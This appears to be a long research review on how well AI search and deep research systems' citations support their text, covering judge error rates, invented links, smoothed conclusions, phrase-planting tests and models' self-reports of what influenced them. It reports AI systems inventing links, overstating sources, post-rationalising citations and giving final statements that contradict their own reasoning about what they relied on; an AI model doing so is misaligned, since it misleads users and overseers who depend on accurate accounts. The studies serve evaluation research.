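A search program made different mistakes from the models, and did relatively well on the early links in a chain of evidence because the question often mentions them. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore combined the model's own citations with retrieval scores and attention scores, including those from AT2. This improved the results of all six models they tried, with an average relative gain of at least 5%. The attention scores helped most with long answers, and the retrieval scores helped most with chains of evidence.

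### How far to trust automatic judges

Most answers have no list of correct documents, so the scores depend on a judge. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had 15 researchers assess 80 claims from reports on computer science, and compared their verdicts with those of a language-model judge. In 69% of cases, the judge and the researcher agreed on whether the claim was fully supported, and in 75% they agreed on individual citations. In 85% of the disagreements over full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected.

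Much of the disagreement was over claims from one system, Elicit, because the researchers found those claims hard to understand. Without them, agreement rose to 75% and 81%. A terse statement such as "Coverage: extended" can mean several things, and the verdict depends on which meaning the judge assumes. A better judge wouldn't necessarily help, since the problem is partly in the statement itself.

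Leung and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges mostly erred by rejecting citations that did support their claims. They tested eight models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a report on 25 topics, after planting errors in about 60% of the claims. The judges caught between 86% and nearly all of the planted errors, depending on the kind of error. But they also rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the valid citations. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences between the models' overall scores for support were within the margin of error.

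A difference of that size can determine how good a system appears to be. Let s be the true share of supported citations, m the share of good citations that the judge rejects, and f the share of bad ones that it accepts. Then

share accepted = s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f

If 80% of a system's citations are sound and the judge never accepts a bad one, the measured share is 66% with m at 0.18 and 42% with m at 0.47. The rates from this experiment may not hold elsewhere. All the claims came from one deliberately corrupted report, and fewer than a fifth of the citations supported their claims, so the rejection rates are estimated from about 115 cases. Six language models, including two of the eight tested, produced the initial version of the correct labels, although a human reviewer checked every label.

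The judges in the two studies may have erred in opposite directions because they did different work. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the judge read short excerpts that the reporting systems supplied, while the judges that Leung and colleagues tested had to find the relevant facts in a whole web page. Some disagreement with a judge also comes from differences in strictness, which exist between people too. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of the claims that person labelled, and with the other on 94.1% of a separate set. It flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it was more willing to call a claim overstated.

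Evidence spread over several sources causes a different problem. Buchmann and Gurevych avoided automatic judges because earlier research had found that their accuracy can fall to about 50% in complex cases, which is no better than guessing if half the citations are good. In an example from Shen and colleagues, an answer states that Jane Austen died in 1817, and then that she died earlier than Anne Brontë, who died in 1849. Each sentence has its own reference, and the second reference covers only Anne Brontë. The second sentence therefore scores zero, although the two references together prove it. A judge can also make the opposite error by using facts from its training data that are missing from the sources. If it has learned that Kinshasa is the capital, it may accept the report of the coup as complete evidence.

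Asking several judges to vote doesn't solve this. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that an average of several arbitrary thresholds still has no connection to the truth, and recommends tying the scores to cases with known answers. An investigator can do this by checking a sample of citations by hand, estimating m and f from it, and solving the formula above for s:

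s = (share accepted − f) / (1 − m − f)

If a judge accepts half of all citations, rejects 30% of the sound ones (m = 0.30) and accepts 5% of the unsound ones (f = 0.05), then about 69% of the citations are sound. This calculation corrects the overall rate, but it doesn't show which of the rejected citations were sound.

### Matching the choices of human authors

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard*, ask whether a model cites what a human author would have cited for the same text, rather than whether the cited source supports the text. Their system searches the literature before it decides. On CiteME, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify the paper behind a scientific claim, it was right 68.1% of the time, about ten percentage points better than the earlier baseline. People scored 69.2%. One practical reason for adding a search, according to the preprint, *CiteGuard*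 (2025), is that a language-model judge often needs the relevant extract from the cited work, which isn't always available.

A match with the author's choice is indirect evidence that the cited paper supports the sentence, since authors also cite papers for being first or well known. A mismatch is even weaker evidence that support is missing, because people missed the author's choice about 31% of the time and several papers may support the same sentence equally well. To allow for this second possibility, Choi and colleagues also have their system suggest valid alternatives. The method suits scientific writing, where millions of published citations are available for comparison. The shop's assistant has no such record, so someone still has to compare its answer with the warranty passage.

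## How often citations in deployed systems support the text

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang published the first large audit of citations in AI search products. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat wrote, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence next to them. Many companies now also offer deep research agents, which search and read many sources over many steps and write a report with citations, often dozens of them. The results of recent audits depend heavily on what the auditors count as a failure.

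### Links to pages that don't exist

The simplest way a citation can fail is that its link doesn't load. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. When an address failed to load, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed and later disappeared, but if it had no copy from any date, they concluded that the system had probably invented the address.

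| System | Links | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
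| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The archive had no copy of any dead link from the four GPT models, which suggests that the models generated these addresses instead of copying them from search results. Nearly two-thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once worked, as expected if it finds real pages through a slightly outdated search index.

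Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% versus 4.8%, pooled). But they tested only two such agents, and almost three-quarters of the links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight other models. Their claim that the rates are lower bounds is also doubtful, because a real page that the archive missed and that later went offline counts as invented, which makes the rates too high.

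They also tested slightly newer models on 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Dead links made up 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's citations, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and checks the archive, and let them correct their citations before finishing an answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links because of timeouts, paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. In a sample of these, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points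 to each rate. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

### Real pages that don't support the statement

A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. A program paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates. These are the results for eight of the models:

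| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

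For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. Among the 11 leading commercial models, the share of citations that supported the text ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5 Mini's citations usually lead to a page on the right subject, but about six times in ten the judge didn't find the stated facts there. The three open models produced valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls, such as web searches, agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make. They tested seven limits and measured citation support at each one.

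| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper gives the average fall as "approximately 42%", meaning 42 percentage points. In relative terms, the falls were 79% and 28%. At every level, over 92% of links worked and over 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. They suggest that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to credit a fact to the wrong page or merge facts from different pages.

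The downward trend is fairly convincing because it appears in both models, and a judge that was equally strict at every level could not have produced it. Its size is much less certain, partly because Onweller and colleagues don't report how many citations they checked at each level. For Claude Opus 4.6 at ten calls, 92.3% of links worked and 74.4% of statements had support, which would fit 36 and 29 citations out of 39. With a sample that small, the second figure would have a margin of error of about 14 points. GPT-5.4's scores also differ between tests. It scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but only 17% to 37% in this test with caps of 70 or more. The test doesn't isolate the effect of information overload either, because a longer search may lead to a longer report with more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

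The absolute levels of support are also uncertain because Onweller and colleagues don't report how often the judge agreed with people, though they calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. If it rejected 18% to 47% of valid citations, like the judges that Leung and colleagues tested, and accepted no invalid ones, GPT-5.4's true rate of support would be between 58% and 90%, not 48%.

The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) of each page. The paper doesn't specify whether the support judge had the same limit. If it did, it would have missed facts further down the page. The paper scored "uncertain" verdicts as failures and treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant to cover only the last one. These choices all tend to lower the measured support. The authors work at PricewaterhouseCoopers,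 a consultancy, and recommend that developers build this kind of monitoring into their products. Independent replication would be valuable, especially for the search-depth test.

### Why audits disagree

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and deep research agents on eight measures. It broke each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, similar to the support rates for the leading models above. Other audits found far fewer failures. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims in the summaries that Google places above its search results, and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. Rao and colleagues note that DeepResearch Bench, from which Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions, had measured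 citation accuracy of 78% to 94%.

Differences in the task probably explain part of the gap, because a short summary for a trending search needs less synthesis than a long report on a difficult question. The result also depends on whether an audit scores whole sentences or individual claims. Suppose the shop's assistant writes that the warranty lasts two years, starts on the date of purchase and covers accidental damage, and the cited page supports only the first two points. A sentence-level audit would count the sentence as unsupported, while a claim-level audit would count two of the three claims as supported.

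Audits also differ in which sources they check. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the claims in assistants' answers with every page that their searches had returned. Many claims were supported only by pages that the answer didn't cite. An audit of citations counts such a claim as a failure, even though the search had returned evidence for it.

An automatic verifier's errors matter more when failures are rare. Martinez reports that the verifier used in the audit of Google's summaries was right on 95.6% of a manually checked sample. An error rate of 4.4% would make little difference to a measured failure rate of 50%, but could substantially distort a measured rate of 11%.

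The same product also gives different answers to the same question. In a 45-day study of four AI search engines, which Martinez describes, only about 34% to 42% of the sources in either of two daily answers appeared in both. Comparing systems within one audit is therefore safer than comparing rates from different audits.

### Which step introduces the error

A deep research agent often consists of several language-model agents with different jobs. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One system also has a reporter that writes the chapters. Facts and citations can go wrong whenever one agent passes text to the next.

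Comparing the final report with the web pages can show that a sentence lacks support, but not which agent caused the problem. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare an agent's sentence with the text that the agent received. If that text doesn't fully support the sentence, the agent has added something of its own, which they call a hallucination. If the sentence depends on a passage without a citation, the agent had no source to cite. An agent can also use cited material correctly but omit some or all of the citations. If they find none of these errors, they repeat the test on the agent that wrote the supporting passage, until they find an error or reach a web page.

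They applied this to 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. Citation recall here covers only sentences that need a citation.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors in the final report were problems with citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a source document. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a page that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit runs a small open model at every step, while the other two use stronger models for their orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, but they didn't swap the models to test it.

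The orchestrator's large share of the errors is partly a result of the method. The trace works backwards from the final report and stops at the first error, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is counted against the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested the agents separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences and its orchestrator in 31%. Many of the researcher's mistakes may never have reached the final report. Agents that condensed one document at a time did best, with error rates of 1% to 15%. AI-Q's searcher had an error rate of 62% when it summarised all the results for a query together.

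These findings suggested two changes to AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator extracts from web pages instead of the researcher's notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. Telling it not to use information without citations raised recall to 69.6%. The standard errors are three to four points, so both gains could be due to chance. The automatic labels matched people's labels for only 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

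### Conclusions stronger than the sources

A report can cite real pages that support its individual statements and still reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't justify. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call a conclusion smoothed if some of the evidence supports it but all of it together justifies only a weaker or narrower conclusion. In one example, Gemini Deep Research wrote about protecting connected cars from fake satellite-positioning signals. It concluded that if a car also uses motion sensors and laser-based map matching, even a perfect fake signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". According to the judge's summary of the cited documents, this combination often detects or limits such attacks but can fail or respond late.

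The SmoothScore method first extracts a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any qualifications. For each conclusion, a language model reads every document cited anywhere in the report and makes two searches. The support search collects findings that back the conclusion, and the skeptic search collects findings that contradict it, limit it or show that it holds only under certain conditions.

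A program groups all the findings by topic, so that evidence on the same point appears together. GPT-5 then acts as the judge. Its instructions forbid it to decide by counting the findings on each side, because several may repeat the same result. It scores the conclusion by the smallest change that would make it fit the evidence:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
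| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or the degree of certainty |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table gives the results for the largest set, which has 65 questions about AI research, and the share of cited pages that each system opened.

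| System | Mean score | Scores of 3 or more | Scores of 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 0.9% |
| QUEST (open) | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | Not available |

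Luna opened only 95 of the 496 pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the cited pages. It worked mostly from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters and may well leave out qualifications in the full text. The figures for the Claude models are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content encrypted. The researchers could count full-page fetches, but they could not see how much text the models had received from the search.

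Opening more pages didn't guarantee better conclusions. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited and still had a mean score of 2.50. However, it sees only short extracts, which another model selects from each page based on what QUEST is searching for.

An experiment gives better evidence that reading the full documents matters. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports with the full text of the documents they had originally cited, with added instructions, or with both. The instructions were to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements and avoid conclusive language without clear support. With the documents alone, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. It fell to 26% and 44% with the instructions alone, and to 12% and 25% with both. Some improvement from the instructions was to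 be expected, because SmoothScore measures much the same qualities the models were told to show, but the instructions worked much better when the models had the full documents.

GPT-5 was the judge, and the two OpenAI models scored best, so the scores may be biased towards OpenAI's models. To check this, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini by hand, but none from Claude models. The comparison used one researcher's scores, which ranked the three systems in the same order as GPT-5's did. Judge models from Google and Anthropic also produced that order. But the gap between Luna and Gemini was 1.33 points in GPT-5's scores and only 0.75 in the researcher's, and the researcher agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's scores of 3 or more. The ranking of these three systems is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

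Sentence-by-sentence checking misses smoothing because it compares each statement only with the source cited beside it. One report claimed that three techniques for reducing computing costs would together let very large models run without a matching increase in response time. The sources showed that each technique could help in particular settings, but none tested all three together. A checker that looked at each technique separately would find support for it. A conclusion can also match the source cited beside it while another source in the same report contradicts it.

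Checking individual sentences also can't detect important omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's summaries for health questions, mentions an earlier audit in which the vast majority of answers about baby care and pregnancy omitted basic medical safeguards. Every sentence in such an answer could have a sound citation. SmoothScore has a related limitation, because its skeptic search covers only the documents the report cites. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that deep research agents gave highly one-sided answers to debate questions. If such an agent cites only sources that favour one side, the skeptic search may find nothing against its conclusion.

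## Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can pass a check that the source supports the answer even if the model wrote the answer from parametric memory and then attached a passage that agreed with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They suspect that models often do it by shallow word matching.

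In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that can answer without the documents, and that chooses a citation by matching the word "Berlin", might cite either. If it cited the nightlife document, that would be an ordinary error that a support check could catch. But if it cited the first document, the citation would be correct, and the output would look the same as that of a model that had taken its answer from that document.

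### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions:

1. The cited document is among those the system retrieved for the answer.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally affected the claim.

Models often attach a citation to only part of a claim. For example, a model may attach its citation to "Carl Weathers" when the claim is that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. A document that merely contains his name doesn't support that claim.

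The second condition makes this definition narrower than faithfulness in general. In the warranty example, the model based its answer on a passage it misread. A faithful explanation of that answer would include the passage, but a citation to it is unfaithful under this definition because the passage doesn't support the answer.

Support checks cover the second condition, but hardly anyone checks the third. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which builds on the definition, calls the causal influence of cited documents an unverified assumption. Wallat and colleagues propose two tests of that influence. In the first, someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, and the model should either change its statement or reach it by another route, such as other evidence or memory. In the second, someone adds irrelevant documents, and if the answer stays the same, the citations should too. They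 ran only the second test, because the first would require seeing which route the model took.

### Planting phrases in other documents

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to give cited answers. They gave it 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. From each answer, they took a cited phrase, usually about four tokens long, and appended it to another document. They then put that document in the context and had the model answer again.

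In one case they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a document about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model again answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed, but it now cited the Nixon document as well as the two it had cited before.

They planted phrases in three kinds of document. The new answer sometimes used different words, so they counted only the trials in which the original phrase recurred.

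| Document with the planted phrase | Trials | Phrase recurred | Model cited the planted document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's abstract generalizes the highest figure to claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. Its conclusion more accurately gives 57% as a share of the insertions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the broader claim, giving 57% as the share of citations in current systems for which the model answered from memory and found a source afterwards.

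The experiment can't establish that share. Every trial behind the 57% contains a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, and the count leaves out the original citations, which may all have been faithful. Command-R+ cites three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered one without dropping any of the others. The rate also depends on the denominator, and would be 39% if the trials in which the phrase didn't recur counted as passes.

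The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. Command-R+ may have taken the actor's name from a genuine source and then cited every document that contained it. A model that answers from memory but picks its citations carefully would never cite the planted document, so it would pass the test even though all its citations were post-rationalised. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than 57%. The result does show that matching words can be enough to get a document cited, at least by Command-R+.

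### Could the planted documents have supported the answers?

A citation to a planted document might be legitimate if the added phrase completed the claim. To check this, Wallat and colleagues repeated the questions from trials in which the model had cited the planted document, this time with fewer documents. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the original statement again.

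| Document with the planted phrase | Planted document alone | One originally cited document | All originally cited documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16% | 30% | 30% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 21% | 37% | 41% |
| Cited before for something else | 14% | 32% | 40% |

They had expected to recover the statement from almost none of the planted documents and from many more of the original ones. They still conclude that most planted documents don't contain the claim. They are probably right, since a speech by Nixon with an actor's name at the end doesn't establish who played Apollo Creed. But the check is weak evidence for this conclusion. The statement wasn't recovered in about 60% to 70% of cases even with the originally cited documents, so failing to recover it doesn't show that a document lacks the claim.

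The recoveries from planted documents have several possible explanations. The model may have already known the answer, a few of the documents may have contained the claim after all, or the added phrase may have acted as a hint. If the phrase was a hint, the planted document did influence the answer, and the citation was unfaithful only because the document didn't support the claim.

### A smaller rate with a control

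Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and added a control without the planted words. In their main version, they appended four words from the answer to a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite. The control was therefore identical to the original prompt. Because they always took the model's most probable token, the model repeated its original answer in the control and never cited that passage, so the planted words accounted for every new citation of it.

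The model cited the planted passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions. On two other sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the rates were 9.1% and 14.8%, and on a set based on web pages, the rate was 2.9%. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he plays the Joker. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

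These rates are far below 57%, though the models and the scoring differ. One likely reason is that the prompt allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage could be cited only by replacing the real source. For random documents, where there is less reason to add a citation, the two studies report similar rates (10.8% and 12% on Natural Questions).

Khan and Bhuyan report roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, again measured after planting. They acknowledge that the model may simply have followed instructions, since the prompt told it to answer only from the passages and the planted words were in the cited passage. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the result.

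They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model with rewards for correct answers. None improved detectably, and the study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points. One agent was three points worse on the questions based on web pages. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because such rewards don't depend on which passage the agent cites. But the agents were given fixed passages in this test, and they might cite differently when they run their own searches.

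Removing the cited text is a more direct test because it involves no planted text. *OmniTrace* (2026) applies this test to Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes text, audio and video. The researchers asked the model to cite a source after each sentence, then hid the parts it cited. Hiding the same number of parts chosen by their own attribution method had 1.7 times as much effect for documents, 3.1 times as much for audio, and the same effect for video. The model's citations often missed the material that mattered most, but this doesn't show how many of them had no effect at all. Asking for citations also lowered the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%, so the request can change the answer that the citations are supposed to explain.

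### Can a model report what it depended on?

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should cite its own memory when an answer comes from it. This would help only if models could identify which answers come from memory. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related ability they call self-attribution, which means naming a piece of supplied information if and only if the answer depended on it.

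The researchers define dependence by running the model again without the user's suggestion. Suppose a customer writes, "I think the warranty lasts two years, but I'm not sure," and the assistant answers "two years". The researchers would ask the same question four times without the customer's suggestion. If "two years" comes up at most once, they count the suggestion as influential. If it comes up three or four times, they count it as non-influential, because the assistant would probably have given that answer anyway. They leave out cases where it comes up twice. They also count a suggestion as non-influential if the assistant rejects it.

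Each response ends with a line stating what the answer relied on. Failing to name an influential suggestion is an omission, and naming a non-influential one is a false attribution. The score counts both errors:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential pieces named + share of non-influential pieces not named)

A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the user or if it never does. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. The table shows five of them, and a small open model before and after the training Zhou and colleagues devised.

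| Model | Influential suggestions named | Non-influential suggestions named | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Most of the leading models rarely disclosed that a suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini usually did, but it credited the user almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference. Suggestions seldom changed these models' answers, so each score rests on only the 126 to 396 cases where one did. The test also used users' suggestions, not retrieved passages, so it doesn't measure how faithfully these models cite documents.

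In the training method, CREDIT, researchers fine-tune a model on corrected versions of its own responses. A program reruns the questions to find what influenced each answer, then rewrites only the last line of each response to match. If a suggestion influenced the answer, the program names it in the new line and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, the program writes that the model relied on nothing supplied.

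This training raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90 on a test set of 105 trivia questions. A fairer comparison with the leading models uses the 1,708 questions that they also answered, on which the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. Training on the same responses with shuffled labels left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, so the gain came from the labels, not from practice in writing the line.

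When a suggestion is wrong and the model adopts it, the suggestion was almost certainly the reason. A rule that attributes the answer to the user whenever it matches the suggestion scores 0.94 to 0.99 on wrong suggestions, matching or beating CREDIT. When the suggestion is correct, the model may have known the answer already, and the rule scores 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen3 models. CREDIT scores 0.72 to 0.83 in the same cases, so it adds information that a user couldn't get by comparing the answer with her suggestion.

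### Why acknowledgement in the reasoning wasn't enough

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, often where users can't see it. Verbalisation fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model to mention in that reasoning when something in the prompt is influencing it. Zhou and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline. In the reasoning of each influential example, they inserted a sentence saying that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer, and they trained Qwen3-8B on the edited examples.

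The trained model's reasoning distinguished influential from non-influential suggestions with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answers scored only 0.50. This may have been because the training examples still ended with the model's original last line, in which it had denied relying on most of the influential suggestions. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the training without counting that line. The reasoning scored 0.73, but the model still named none of the 52 influential suggestions in its final answers.

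The contradictory last line therefore doesn't explain the failure. More likely, the model learned to write a certain kind of sentence in a certain place, and nothing in the training rewarded it for carrying the admission into the answer. Results from CREDIT fit this explanation. Training only on the final answer and its last line worked at least as well as training on the whole response. After full CREDIT training, when the reasoning contained a draft of the last line, the final version contradicted that draft 26% of the time, compared with 2% before training.

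In these contradictions, the final line can wrongly deny or wrongly claim that the answer depended on the prompt. In one response, the reasoning correctly attributes the answer "Fidel Castro" to a tag in the prompt, but the final line states that the model relied on nothing supplied. In another, a user correctly suggests that Monopoly has 32 houses. The reasoning attributes the answer to the model's own knowledge, and the model gave the same number in all four runs without the suggestion, but the final line states that it would not have given this answer without the user. A fluent statement about what an answer depended on can therefore be wrong even when the model was trained to make such statements.

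### How far the training transfers

Zhou and colleagues trained models on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also rose on two kinds of information absent from training, from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in tags before the question and from 0.68 to 0.79 for suggestions from users who claimed to be experts. Rewording the prompts reduced these gains to 0.04 and 0.08.

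The result closest to document citation comes from science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of cases where it influenced the answer and in 65% where it didn't. After training, these figures were 86% to 92% and 21% to 38%, depending on the training run. The model credited passages that made no difference much less often, and this is the error that resembles post-rationalisation.

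Training didn't help with notes in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. The trained Qwen3-8B named only 28% of the notes that influenced its answers. When the note was worded more neutrally, the model almost always gave the answer stated in it, even when that answer was wrong, but named the note in only 2% of the cases where it had an influence. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting other sources, with accuracy on tool outputs falling from 0.72 to 0.53. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the fully trained Qwen3-8B reached an accuracy of only 0.75.

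An investigator who can rerun the model should do so rather than rely on its statement. One extra run without the suggestion matched the labels from four runs with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because that run was one of the four. CREDIT is useful mainly to people who see one response and can't rerun the model.

### When the model knew the fact and also read it

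A removal test is harder to interpret when the model already knew the fact. Suppose three assistants all answer "two years" and cite the warranty passage:

| How the assistant works | Answer without the passage | Answer if the passage is changed to "three years" |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know the term and takes it from the passage | None, or a guess | "Three years" |
| It knows the term but follows the passage if they differ | "Two years" | "Three years" |
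| It knows the term and ignores the passage | "Two years" | "Two years" |

A removal test finds no dependence for either the second or the third assistant, so it can't distinguish them. CREDIT would train both to state that they relied on none of the supplied material. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a source can reinforce an answer without changing it, and that their label doesn't rule out such internal reliance. Rewriting the passage distinguishes the two assistants, but it shows only that the second follows the passage when the passage and its memory disagree. It doesn't show whether the passage or memory supplied "two years" when they agreed.

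The definition by Wallat and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because "causally affected" could refer to either test. Their condition about altered documents also allows the statement to stay the same if the model reaches it in another way, so even the third assistant's unchanged answer doesn't prove that its citation is unfaithful.

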